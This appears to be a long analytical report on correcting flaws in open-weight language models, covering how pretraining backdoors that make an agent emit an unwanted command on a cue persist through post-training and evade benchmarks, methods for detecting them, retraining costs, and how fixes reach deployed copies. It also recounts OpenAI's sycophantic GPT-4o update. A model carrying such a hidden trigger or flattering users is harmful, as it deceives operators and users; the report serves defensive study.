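| After training on preferred answers | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 10.5% |

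The percentages look more dramatic than they would for a single attempt. The team gave the model each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the unwanted command appeared at least once. If the chance on one attempt is p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)³²

If every prompt were equally susceptible, a rate of 92.7% could therefore come from a chance of about 8% per attempt, and a rate of 10.5% from about 0.35%. The average chance per attempt would be higher if some prompts set off the backdoor much more often than others. The researchers chose this measure because an agent in daily use may meet the cue many times, and an attacker needs to succeed only once.

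With the more effective cue, the final rate was 13.1% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for the largest. If the trend continues, backdoors will persist more in the models that operators most want to use, but three small models are too few to extrapolate from with confidence.

The first stage of clean training made the backdoor work more often. It had rarely worked straight after pre-training, because the base model had not yet learned the format of a conversation. An operator who tested only the base model would have seen little sign of it.

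An operator comparing models by their published benchmark scores would also have had no reason to suspect a flaw. After pre-training, the largest models with a backdoor averaged 58.5% on five general tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After all the later training stages, they chose the right first word of a command slightly more often than the clean model did. Without the cue, the unwanted command appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts.

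### Whether clean training wears a backdoor away

There is some evidence that an operator can weaken a backdoor without finding it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that made it switch from English to German, then continued its pre-training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor, which had worked almost every time, slowly became less reliable.

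The researchers suggest that enough clean training may eventually remove some backdoors, but they don't know how much is enough. They tried three versions of the backdoor, all of which worked nearly perfectly at the start, and each faded at a different rate. One faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 training steps.

Souly and colleagues also call earlier findings on persistence inconclusive. One study found that backdoors from pre-training survived post-training, but its larger models were trained on unrealistically little text. Another found that backdoors were more persistent in large models, but those backdoors did not come from pre-training. Souly and colleagues didn't test realistic post-training, but Hu and colleagues have since done so, using models trained on a realistic amount of text for their size.

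The two sets of results are compatible. Hu and colleagues trained their models to hold conversations and use a command line, so little in the training would have changed what the models had learned about the cue. Souly and colleagues returned theirs to general pre-training, which adjusts the weights much more broadly. Their 1,700 steps, more than three billion tokens at that model's usual batch size, are also far more training than most operators do.

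Souly and colleagues could also watch the backdoor fade because they knew the cue, which an operator usually doesn't.

### Looking for a backdoor without the training data

In 2026, researchers published several methods for finding backdoors, but few suit an operator who has only the weights. *BackFlush* (2026) describes the limits of some earlier ones. SANDE requires the operator to know in advance what the backdoor does. ConfGuard looks for unusually confident answers, and becomes impractical when it has to search a large vocabulary for the cue that triggers the backdoor. POTS repeatedly fine-tunes a model on clean data and tracks how the weights drift, but it treats anything planted early in training as normal, so it is unsuitable for the backdoors an operator is least able to deal with.

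*ToxScreen* (2026) assumes something close to an operator's position, where the person checking the model has the weights but not the training data, and knows which behaviour to worry about. The method adds each candidate string from a list to a set of prompts and ranks the strings by how often the behaviour appears. It found the planted cue wherever the backdoor worked well. Three methods that used the model's gradients to construct a cue never found it. They produced strings that would make the model misbehave in general, which gave no information about the backdoor.

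The ranking works only if the real cue, or something close to it, is on the list. A bank worried about its coding model could try the names of its own projects, products and suppliers, but not every phrase that might appear in its code. *ToxScreen* also found that some models with backdoors scored very differently from clean ones on tests of truthfulness, so the ordinary scores in the study by Hu and colleagues don't mean that benchmarks will miss every backdoor.

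*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) describes a program that works without a list or the weights. It gives a model an ordinary prompt, feeds the answer back as the next prompt, and repeats this up to ten times. Some of these chains produce the cue without being given it. Chains that began with requests for a joke, a sum and a coffee recipe each reached a cue within a few steps.

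The experiment covered six open-weight models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, with 20 starting prompts for each. Feeding a model's answers back to it in a chain exposed the backdoor for 19.2% of the 120 combinations of model and prompt, and 92% of the alarms were correct. Repeating the same prompt without feeding the answers back worked for only one combination.

A rate of 19.2% is more useful than it seems, because one success is enough to identify a bad model. If every prompt had the same independent chance, 20 prompts would miss a backdoor only about once in 70 models:

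(1 − 0.192)²⁰ ≈ 0.014

The method missed one model in six. Some backdoors are evidently much harder to reach than others, so a clean result is only limited evidence that a model has no backdoor. Hasan and Hossain's backdoors also came from fine-tuning, and backdoors from pre-training may not surface as easily.

Backdoor detection works better for add-on files, such as the low-rank additions that operators download to adapt a model. *LoRAScan* (2026) monitors the numbers inside the add-on and rejects prompts that produce a sudden spike. In tests on nearly 25,000 prompts, half of which contained a cue, it rejected 98.49% of the prompts with a cue and accepted 96.59% of the others. It doesn't look for backdoors in the underlying model.

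### Ordinary bias and factual errors

The best experiments on what survives further training concern knowledge that someone wants to keep from attackers, or behaviour that someone planted. O'Brien and colleagues studied biological threats, and Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects. Neither team tested whether a corrected date, a balanced account of a border dispute or a fairer description of an ethnic group lasts. Their results may not apply to repairs of everyday flaws like these.

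Correcting a factual error differs from removing dangerous knowledge because the operator wants the model to give a new answer. That may help the correction last, since later training text will often agree with the new answer. The documents the law firm adds next year, for example, will mostly cite the current tenancy law, though any old case files among them could weaken the correction.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether false information could override a model's correct knowledge about biological threats. They had a language model rewrite scientific papers to contain errors, and mixed the results into the last part of pre-training. It didn't work, and training filtered models on the false papers often raised their scores on questions about these threats. The team suspects that the errors were too unconnected to form a coherent belief and that the papers still familiarised the models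 with the subject. An operator who wants to correct a mistaken belief might infer that scattered corrections are not enough, although this experiment tried to instil errors rather than correct them.

Bias resembles toxicity more than it resembles scientific knowledge, and filtering training data has worked less well against toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on text filtered to remove harmful content, and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune back into harmful behaviour than unfiltered models. The researchers suggest that a model needs particular facts to answer a question about virology, and that those facts come from a small number of documents. It needs no such facts to be rude, so removing rude documents doesn't remove the ability.

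If the same holds for bias, a corrected version from the developer may be no more durable than an operator's own fine-tuning. That would weaken the argument for waiting when a slant runs throughout the training data, which is one of the cases where the argument otherwise looks strongest. This is still a hypothesis, as O'Brien and colleagues say.

Perplexity's correction of DeepSeek-R1 largely failed in Chinese and weakened in a quantised copy. An operator correcting a bias or an error can check for both problems by writing a few hundred questions before making the change, translating them into every language its users speak, and running them on the exact copy it plans to use. It should run them again whenever it fine-tunes or compresses the model. A list of correct answers is enough to check a factual correction, but for a bias somebody has to read the model's answers and decide whether they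 are fair.

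## What retraining costs and who besides the developer could do it

Several of the most durable corrections in those experiments came from changing the pre-training data, which requires training the model again. Whether that is a realistic fix depends largely on the cost. Anyone can estimate the cost of the computation from the size of the model and the amount of training text.

### The cost of one training run

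For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, the number of operations is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each weight, the network does two operations to make a prediction, multiplying the weight by an incoming number and adding the result to a running total. Working back from the error takes about four more, two to pass the error to the previous layer and two to calculate how the weight should change.

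Suppose a developer retrains a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

If a modern graphics processor (GPU) performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes about 4.4 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $9 million, and 1,024 GPUs would need about six months to finish it. Fine-tuning the same model on 100 million tokens takes about 29 GPU-hours and costs less than $60.

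The assumed speed is realistic. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) measured speeds of 3.82 to 4.15 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per GPU. Its three-billion-parameter model took about 6,300 GPU-hours to train on 500 billion tokens, close to the 6,250 predicted by the rule.

The price is less certain. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) assumes $1.50 an hour for a much slower chip, which would bring the cost of the 70-billion-parameter example to about $21 million. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses Amazon's price of $14.208 an hour for Nvidia's newer B200. The run would then cost about $31 million, even if the B200 did twice as much useful work per hour.

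The rule also leaves out the extra computation that attention requires on long inputs. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026), a model with 259 million parameters took 27.9 GPU-hours to train on passages of 512 tokens and 83.4 GPU-hours on passages of about 32,000. The increase is proportionally smaller in large models, where the rest of the network uses a larger share of the computation.

Many recent open-weight models are mixtures of experts. They split part of each layer into many sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few. For these models, N counts only the active parameters, the ones that process a given token. Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026), in *Project Greenhouse*, describe a model that the open research project Marin is training on 18 trillion tokens. It has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active:

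6 × (23 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about 40% of the computation in the dense example, even though the model is more than seven times as large. At the same speed and price, it would cost about $3.5 million. The real cost is probably higher, because all 535 billion parameters still have to fit in memory and passing tokens between experts slows the GPUs.

### What developers report

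A few developers of open models have published the hours they used for training. *EngGPT2* (2026) gives a total for each training stage, and *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives one for a project that continued the pre-training of an existing model. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes a small model trained from scratch on Nvidia RTX 5090 gaming cards.

| Model | Chip | GPU-hours | Cost |
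|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | H800 | about 2.8 million | $5.576 million |
| Olmo 3 32B, reasoning version | H100 | about 1.4 million | $2.75 million |
| *EngGPT2* | mainly A100 | about 250,000 | €500,000 |
| The Indic model (continued pre-training and later stages) | H200 | about 53,000 | about $106,000 at $2 an hour |
| *Puro-2B* | RTX 5090 | about 22,500 | under $5,090 |

The chips differ in speed, so the hours are not directly comparable. Puro-2B's budget works out to less than 23 cents an hour, but gaming cards have too little memory, and the connections between them are too slow, for a much larger model.

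Real runs also take more GPU-hours than the rule predicts. For Olmo 3 32B, which saw 5.5 trillion tokens in its main pre-training phase, the rule predicts about 730,000 GPU-hours. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) report about 1.05 million in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*. Part of the difference comes from crashes and other engineering problems, which Ettinger and colleagues include in their account of the run.

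### Costs outside the final run

The final training run accounts for the smaller part of the compute used to develop a model. Morrison and colleagues counted every GPU-hour that went into the two sizes of Olmo 3. The final runs took 1.49 million. Experiments, failed runs and searches for good settings took another 6.85 million, or 82% of the combined total. At $2 an hour, that is about $3 million for the final runs and $13.7 million for the development work. The team also spent 4.87 million hours on slower AMD chips generating training data.

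Large companies show a similar pattern. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated from financial disclosures that final runs made up 10–23% of research computing costs at three AI companies. Their share of computing operations is probably higher, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

A developer correcting a flaw wouldn't have to pay all of these costs again, because it already has a working training recipe. If it only wants to remove some documents, it can keep most of its earlier decisions, but it still needs to find those documents and check on smaller models that removing them does no harm. Casper and colleagues cite a filter that used less than 1% of the computation of the training run that followed, although it also removed many harmless documents. In the 70-billion-parameter example, 1% would cost about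 $90,000.

Making new data can take more compute than filtering old data. *It's All Training* (2026) used 16,044 GPU-hours to develop and produce an artificial training corpus, of which only 6,145 went into the final version. The total excludes calls to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anyone who trains another model on the existing corpus avoids most of this computation.

A new base model also needs post-training. This took 7,128 GPU-hours for the version of Olmo 3 32B that answers directly and 96,561 for the version that reasons first, in addition to a training stage they shared. Most of the energy for the reasoning version went into generating long practice answers for reinforcement learning. At $2 per GPU-hour, repeating that version's post-training would cost about $190,000.

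Staff can cost more than computation. Lin and colleagues describe Thomson, a family of models for professional work that a team of at most three dozen engineers and scientists built from Alibaba's Qwen models. At an assumed $300,000 per person per year, a team of 36 would cost nearly $11 million a year, more than the computation in the 70-billion-parameter example.

Safety test results for the old model don't carry over to the new one. Removing one flaw may have introduced another, so the developer has to test again for dangerous knowledge, unfair treatment of particular groups and unnecessary refusals, in every language the model supports. The computing cost is modest, but specialists have to design many of the tests and judge the answers.

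### What a new model costs its operators

When the developer publishes a corrected model, operators who use a low-rank addition may have to train a new one, because an addition made for one set of weights may be useless on another, even if the architecture is the same. This takes little work if the operator has kept the training examples. Training the addition takes about two-thirds as much computation as full fine-tuning, because the program doesn't calculate changes to the frozen weights.

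The old fine-tuning settings may not work, however. Lin and colleagues trained several base models to rank search results, using the settings that had worked for their own model. The error began to rise during training for two small models, Google's Gemma-4-E2B and MiniCPM5-2B. Both did much better when the team cut the learning rate, or step size, to a fifth of its original value. MiniCPM's score on one group of tests rose from 0.627 to 0.642, slightly above that of the team's own model. An operator can't assume that two versions from one developer are more alike than models from different companies, although they should be.

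Staff time for testing costs more than computation. Moonshot's full set of checks for Kimi K2 uses 240 GPU-hours, or about $480 at $2 per GPU-hour. If a hospital has 2,000 test questions and a clinician spends two minutes on each answer, the review takes about 67 hours. A hospital committee or a bank's risk department may then have to approve the model before anyone can use it.

If 10,000 operators each spent $5,000 to adopt a correction, they would spend $50 million in total, compared with the $9 million the developer spent on computation to produce it. A developer therefore has good reason to save minor corrections for its next planned release.

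### Restarting from an earlier checkpoint

A developer doesn't always have to start again from random weights. If it saved a checkpoint before the model saw the bad data, it can go back to that point, remove the data and continue:

cost of restarting = cost of the full run × (1 − share of training already done)

If the bad data first appeared after 12 of the 15 trillion tokens, restarting from that point would cost 20% of the full run, or about $1.8 million. The developer also needs a record of the order in which the model saw its documents, and ideally the running averages the training program had stored at that point. The loss in quality should be small, because the rest of training can follow the original plan.

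The difficulty is that developers usually shuffle their data. If n bad documents are scattered at random, the first one appears on average after

1 / (n + 1)

of the run. With 99 bad documents, that is after 1% of training, so the developer saves almost nothing. Restarting is much more useful when the bad data belongs to a separate late stage. Olmo 3 32B spent about 44 days on its main pre-training phase and then a day and a half on a stage of selected text meant to improve its mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Its developers could replace a bad dataset in that later stage for a small fraction of the full cost.

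Lin and colleagues restarted a run for a different reason. They wanted a version of their model that could read text in both directions but couldn't afford to train it from scratch. They went back to a checkpoint saved 245 billion tokens into the 287-billion-token run and trained on the remaining text. The checkpoint lacked the stored averages, so they raised the learning rate gradually over the first 200 steps. This took about 340 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 1,600 for the original run. The new version scored lower on general knowledge but ranked search results about equally well. Since they had changed how the model read text, the lower score doesn't show how much restarting alone would reduce quality.

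### Training on separate shards

Another approach is SISA, which researchers at the University of Toronto and the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed in 2019. The developer splits the training data into separate parts, or shards, trains one network on each, and combines the networks' predictions. To remove a document, the developer retrains only the network trained on it.

With ten shards, removing one document costs a tenth of the original training. The saving shrinks quickly when there is more to remove. If k documents are spread at random over S shards, the expected share of networks to retrain is

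1 − (1 − 1/S)ᵏ

If the training data is split into ten shards, deleting ten randomly distributed documents requires retraining on 65% of the shards on average, and deleting 30 requires retraining on 96%. The method suits an occasional request to delete one person's records, but it doesn't help correct a slant that runs through all the data.

Sharding also lowers quality, because each network learns from only one shard. The researchers tested mainly image classifiers and other fairly small models, and accuracy fell more on harder tasks. A language model with ten shards would consist of ten networks, each trained on a tenth of the text. If each were as large as the original model, every answer would also take ten times as much computation.

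### Removing part of a model

A developer can avoid retraining altogether if it isolates risky data in a removable part. The Allen Institute for AI tried this in 2025 with FlexOlmo. Each owner of a private dataset trains its own expert alongside a frozen copy of a shared public model. The institute then joins the experts into a single network, whose output at each layer is a weighted sum:

output = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + gₖEₖ(x)

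E₁ to Eₖ are the experts, and the weights g depend on the text. Someone can remove the third expert without any training by setting g₃ to zero and scaling up the other weights. In the institute's own test, removing the expert trained on news articles made the model worse at a news task but had little effect on most other tasks.

If a developer trains a separate part of a model on isolated data, an operator can later delete that part to remove a flaw the data caused. The developer must decide in advance which data to isolate, and deleting the part also removes everything useful in it. Flaws in the shared public model remain. An ordinary mixture of experts doesn't offer this option, because any document can affect any expert, and all documents affect the layers the experts share. An operator therefore can't remove Chinese political material from DeepSeek-V3 by deleting one expert.

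### Retraining without the original developer

All these methods need the training data or preparation before training, so with most open-weight models only the developer can use them. Lin and colleagues, at the University of Waterloo, argue that organisations should build on fully open models instead. If part of the training text violates an organisation's rules on privacy or licensing, they write, the organisation can remove it and train a new model. They also worry that the developer of an open-weight model may stop releasing improved versions, or release them under stricter terms.

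A project published in October 2026 began with a modest example called Gaggle, a model that ranks search results. The team pre-trained it on 287 billion tokens of public text using one server with eight GPUs. This took about 1,600 GPU-hours, or roughly eight days, and cost about $3,200 at $2 per GPU-hour. They then fine-tuned it on public examples of relevant and irrelevant documents. Gaggle averaged 0.641 across five years of a standard search competition, where higher scores mean better rankings. GPT-6.1 Sol, a commercial model from OpenAI, scored 0.653, and the best of the other specialised rankers scored 0.621.

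The team tried removing data and retraining only at the fine-tuning stage. They used the first version of Gaggle to find examples that people had probably labelled wrongly, deleted 2.6% of the passages marked as relevant, and fine-tuned the pre-trained network again. On one group of tests the score rose from 0.544 to 0.548, more than the typical difference of about 0.001 between repeated runs. On the other group it stayed the same. Removing some of the pre-training text and repeating pre-training would have been a closer test of their argument. They also concede that removing data may make a model worse.

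Larger fully open models exist. Olmo 3's published data includes a pool of nine trillion cleaned tokens. An outsider retraining its 32-billion-parameter reasoning version could skip the development work, reuse the generated data and repeat only the final stages, which would take about 1.2 million GPU-hours, or $2.4 million. LLM360, another open project, has released a 70-billion-parameter model, and Marin's will be much larger if it succeeds.

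Most operators still couldn't pay for retraining. Lin and colleagues accept that reproducing the larger Olmo models is beyond most research groups. The necessary chips exist outside the leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's working AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five best-funded developers together probably used less than half. But these developers' share may grow, and renting a thousand connected GPUs for weeks is much harder than renting eight. A government, a large company or a group of hospitals sharing the cost could more realistically retrain a model than a single hospital could. Whoever retrains the model may also take on some of a developer's legal duties.

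### Whether fully open models are good enough

An operator gains little from being able to retrain a model that does its job badly. Ettinger and colleagues compared the improved reasoning version of their model, Olmo 3.1 32B, with Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model of the same size that learned from about six times as much text:

| Test | Olmo 3.1 32B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 78.1 | 70.9 |
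| Following detailed instructions (IFBench) | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.4 | 88.8 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 57.5 | 67.3 |

Olmo, the fully open model, was ahead on some tests and clearly behind on others. Its own developers ran the comparison, and Alibaba has since released newer models.

Small models show a similar gap. In tests by Lin and colleagues, the best model under about five billion parameters with public training data answered 66.4% of general knowledge questions correctly, while the best with undisclosed data answered 73.1%. Gaggle's base model answered 49.3%. A cheap model can therefore be good enough for one narrow task but unable to replace a general assistant.

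The gap could persist because companies can't lawfully publish some useful data. A company may have a licence to train on a newspaper's archive but not to distribute it, and it can't publish its customers' private conversations. Publishing personal information so that others can remove it from a model would also spread that information further.

Developers can avoid some of these problems by using only public-domain and openly licensed text, as the developers of the open model Comma did, but that leaves them less text to choose from. They can also generate artificial text, but it may contain errors from the model that wrote it, and a company's terms may restrict how others use its model's output. Even a public dataset may not show what was filtered out earlier. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that people can at least inspect and delete individual documents in a dataset, which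 they can't do with weights.

A developer could also let someone else retrain its model without publishing the data, by giving the data, code and checkpoints to a public institute under a confidentiality agreement. The agreement would allow the institute to use them if the developer closed down or refused to correct a serious flaw. It would have to be made in advance, and operators would then depend on the institute instead of the developer.

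## Whether corrected versions and withdrawals reach the copies in use

When a developer retrains a model, the result is a new set of files on a hosting site. The old files stay on the operators' computers. A correction has to pass through five steps before it helps anyone who runs their own copy:

1. Someone notices the fault and reports it.
2. The developer looks for the cause.
3. The developer trains a corrected checkpoint.
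4. The developer publishes the new weights and announces them.
5. Each operator hears about the release, tests it and switches.

A company that serves its own model can monitor how people use it. Casper and colleagues note that nobody can monitor open-weight models centrally, so the developer depends on users to report faults voluntarily, and they often report them to someone else.

Whether a correction reaches the copies in use depends partly on the name the developer publishes it under. Software usually loads a model by its name on the hosting site. If the developer replaces the files under that name, the software gets the new weights at its next download, unless the operator has set it to keep a particular version. If the developer publishes the correction under a new name, the software keeps loading the old model until somebody changes the setting.

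### Stray characters in DeepSeek-V3.1

DeepSeek released V3.1 on 21 August 2025. Users found that it sometimes inserted the Chinese character 极, meaning "extreme", into unrelated text and code. *Deepseek3.1 bugs*, a user's report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, describes the character appearing in file paths, which made the editor unusable for that user. BestHub's *Why DeepSeek V3.1 Keeps Spitting the ‘Extreme’ Token* lists two other forms, the traditional Chinese character and the English word "extreme".

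Some users tried to prevent the fault by adding a rule to the prompt against writing a space followed by a few tokens and then a placeholder or ellipsis. BestHub recommends this for platforms that use the model through another company's service, but gives no results. An operator could also have blocked the character, though this would have damaged ordinary Chinese text.

On 22 September, 32 days after the original release, DeepSeek published corrected weights called V3.1-Terminus. DeepSeek (2025) promised "no more random chars" in its announcement, but on the download page it claims only to have reduced "occasional abnormal characters". DeepSeek doesn't state on either page how often these characters appeared before or after the change.

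Neither page explains the cause, so outside explanations are conjecture. In *Glitch Token Issue in DeepSeek-R1-0528-AWQ*, the user alexchenyu reported seeing the same character in a compressed copy of an earlier DeepSeek model when prompts ran to more than 50,000 tokens. The user suspected that compression had introduced a mismatch with the tokenizer, but the fault persisted after they made sure the tokenizer versions matched. If the two models had the same fault, its cause may be older than V3.1, but they could also have had different faults with the same symptom.

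DeepSeek probably didn't need to repeat pre-training. Its pages list the same base model for V3.1 and Terminus, so the company could have made the correction in post-training. DeepSeek says it made that base model by training the original V3 base on about 839 billion more tokens, mostly to help it handle long documents.

An operator waiting for DeepSeek to correct a flaw in V3's pre-training would have waited up to 16 months. The company released V3 in December 2024 and a preview of V4, its next model pre-trained from scratch, in April 2026. The seven other versions it published in between all built on V3's pre-training.

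### Why operators might not switch

Terminus did worse on some of DeepSeek's own tests. Its score for finding information on the web rose from 30.0 to 38.5, but its score on a Chinese version of the test fell from 49.2 to 45.0, and its competitive programming rating fell from 2,091 to 2,046. Some of the new weights also did not follow the number format DeepSeek had specified for V3.1, a defect the company said it would correct in a later release. A week after Terminus, DeepSeek published an experimental version of V3.2, so an operator that spent two weeks testing Terminus would already have been a release behind.

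Hugging Face counted 229,363 downloads of V3.1 in a month up to early September 2026, and 12,670 of Terminus, the corrected version, in a month up to late July. These figures cover different months and don't show how many copies were running, since one company might download a model repeatedly for automated tests while another downloads it once and serves thousands of customers. Some Terminus users had probably moved on to V4. Still, the flawed version was getting many downloads almost a year after the correction, and DeepSeek's page for V3.1 didn't mention Terminus.

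Other companies also had to adopt the correction before it could reach their users. The Cursor user already knew about Terminus and asked the company to adopt it. In the replies, the user was told that the report would be passed on and was asked to update the editor and check whether the problem remained. The thread closed without an answer. The user could update the editor but couldn't choose which weights the company ran.

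NVIDIA's *deepseek-ai / deepseek-v3.1-terminus* says V3.1-Terminus addresses character problems in earlier models, but NVIDIA still had a page for V3.1 in April 2026.

### Compressed, fine-tuned and merged copies

Many operators run a copy of the developer's model that somebody else has compressed, fine-tuned or combined with another model. Each kind of copy needs its own correction.

When the developer publishes new weights, someone has to quantise them again and upload the result before operators can download a compressed copy. V3.1 has 671 billion parameters, or about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, which takes about 15 hours to download at 100 megabits per second. A copy with four bits per weight takes about half as long, but the person who makes it needs the full version first. Unsloth, a company that makes such copies, was still offering compressed versions of the original V3.1 on its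 page *DeepSeek V3.1 GGUF* in August 2026.

Intermediaries also make their own corrections. Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V3.1* describes how the company fixed the model's chat template, which used a different name from other models for the setting that turns on reasoning. Someone who downloaded Unsloth's copy got a fix missing from DeepSeek's files, but the weights still had the stray-character problem.

For a fine-tuned copy, the safest approach is to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected model. But an organisation that got its copy from a stranger may not know how the fine-tuning was done. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) notes that organisations often have to decide whether to use, block or patch such a model without knowing the supplier's full recipe. They could try adding the difference between the weights of the developer's corrected and flawed models to their own copy, which is the kind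 of addition that McKinney and colleagues used for unlearning. This requires both of the developer's versions, with the same architecture. It works best if the correction and the fine-tuning changed the weights in ways that don't interfere with each other, which the operator can find out only by testing.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them. If a merged model is half V3.1 and half something else, replacing V3.1 with Terminus changes each weight by only half as much as the developer's correction did:

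change in merged model = ½ × (Terminus − V3.1)

That may not be enough to stop the fault. The other half may also descend from V3.1, in which case its maker has to correct it too.

*Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) traced 109,211 models and found that 98,436 of them came from 161 base models, an average of about 611 each. Most were one or two rounds of fine-tuning away from the original. If a developer corrected one of these base models, hundreds of other people would have to update their own versions, and many of them may have finished their projects long ago.

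Developers who adapt an existing model don't always name the one they started from. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 16,977 models flagged as vulnerable, and only 22.2% declared a parent or base model, though some may not have had one. The study also found flagged models in container images, which package a program with everything it needs to run. A container with the weights inside keeps running the old model even if the developer corrects or withdraws it on the hosting site. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that can show whether two models were trained independently, which could help an operator work out whether a correction applies to its copy.

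Version numbers are little help in tracking changes to a model. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) found that 57% of major versions and 65% of minor ones were missing from their owners' repositories. The weights changed in only 48% of the minor versions, so a new minor version may change only the model's description.

### How long old versions stay in use

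The best evidence comes from open-source software. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) followed 323 GitHub projects that use open models and compared each release with the one before it. The projects changed their models in 406 of 2,814 comparisons, or about 14%. They changed ordinary software libraries three times as often. They also tended to add models without removing old ones, sometimes so that a second model could test the first.

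The study doesn't show how many of those projects were ignoring a correction, because a project with no reason to change its model would look the same as one that had missed an important fix. The study's data came from public code, and a hospital or bank may replace its models on a different schedule.

*What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024) found that about half of the list of the 1,000 most popular models on Hugging Face changed from one snapshot to the next, whereas the popular packages on NPM, a site for sharing JavaScript code, were more stable. But popularity mostly reflects current downloads, so a model can drop off the list while every existing copy keeps running.

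*Silent Brothers*, a study by researchers at the security organisations SentinelLABS and Censys, looked directly at copies in use. The researchers scanned the internet over 293 days for computers running Ollama, a program for using open-weight models locally, and found 175,108 that were open to the public. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the most common model families, in that order, by every counting method the researchers used. Google had released Gemma 3 in March 2025, so Gemma2's place suggests that many people kept using an older version. However, a family name can cover more than one version. Ollama puts Qwen2.5 under Qwen2, for example.

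In the same scans, 72% of the compression formats used four bits per weight. Many of these operators therefore need somebody to compress a corrected model before they can use it. SentinelLABS saw only computers left exposed to the internet, whose operators may also be slower than most to update their models.

### OpenAI's two models

OpenAI could reverse its sycophantic GPT-4o update without waiting for anyone else. It finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April 2025, and the problem was clear by Sunday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that late that night the company changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions it gives the model, to reduce the problem, and that on Monday it began restoring the previous version. About 24 hours later, all GPT-4o traffic was going to the older model.

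OpenAI had not yet worked out how to correct the update or fully understood the cause. It could still help users because it had kept a good version and controlled every computer running the bad one.

OpenAI controls only the copies of gpt-oss-120b that it runs itself. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it acknowledges that it can't add protections or revoke access if attackers modify the released models. It also can't repair or withdraw other operators' copies that have ordinary faults. OpenAI could publish a better version, but it wouldn't reach an operator whose computers have no internet connection and whose staff don't read the announcement.

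### Withdrawn models

A developer or host can also stop distributing a model. This makes the model harder to get but doesn't affect copies people already have.

Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2 in April 2024 and took it down soon afterwards, explaining that they had missed a required test for toxic output. People who had already downloaded the weights uploaded copies to Hugging Face under other accounts, which the licence allowed. Anyone could still find the model, but the page hosting it might not mention the missed test.

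Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, stayed online much longer. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported finding child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a collection of links to billions of web images. The model's developers had trained it on part of that collection. The researchers recommended that sites stop distributing, where possible, models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safeguards. LAION published a cleaned version of the dataset in August 2024, which helped people training new models but did not change Stable Diffusion 1.5.

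The same month, Runway, the company that had put Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face, removed it. The timing alone doesn't show that the Stanford report was the reason. Software that downloaded the model from Runway's page stopped working until someone changed the address, but operators with a saved copy were unaffected. Another account soon offered the same weights.

Hosts also withdraw models because a newer one is available. On 11 April 2025 GitHub (2025) retired DeepSeek-V3 from its model service and told users to move to the March update, which it described as improved. It didn't mention a flaw. Users of the service had to choose another model or host, but anyone running their own copy could keep using it.

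### The case for copies that don't change

Operators don't always want the developer to be able to update their copies. OpenAI delivered the sycophantic GPT-4o update to users the same way it later delivered the reversal. It admits that it didn't proactively announce the update because it expected the change to be subtle. By then it had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in less than a year. An operator with its own copy would have avoided the sycophantic version without doing anything.

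A bank that has carefully tested and approved a model for sorting complaints wants to keep using that same model. Some providers of closed models offer dated versions that don't change, but the providers decide when to retire them. The bank can keep an open-weight model for as long as it has computers that can run it.

An operator that keeps its old copies can also reverse a bad update itself. For example, a company that moved from DeepSeek's March 2025 update to V3.1 and began to see stray characters could switch back the same day if it still had the earlier weights, prompts and settings. It wouldn't need DeepSeek to find the cause or train anything.

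A saved copy protects the operator if the developer closes down, changes its licence or loses interest. People who copied Stable Diffusion 1.5 made Runway's withdrawal of the model less effective, but their copies also kept research projects and small businesses running.

A stable copy also keeps its flaws. An operator that wants this independence has to do some of the work a provider would otherwise do, including following announcements, keeping a list of every copy it runs and testing corrections when they appear.

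### Waiting, replacing or retiring

An operator that can't repair a flaw can wait for a correction, replace the model or retire it. The choice depends mainly on how much harm the flaw could do while the operator waits.

In a hypothetical case, a hospital uses a model to turn doctors' dictated notes into 1,000 prescriptions a week. The hospital finds that the model gets the dose wrong in 0.2% of them, or two a week. A pharmacist checks every prescription and catches 95% of the errors. The developer expects to publish a correction in five weeks, and the hospital needs three weeks to test it.

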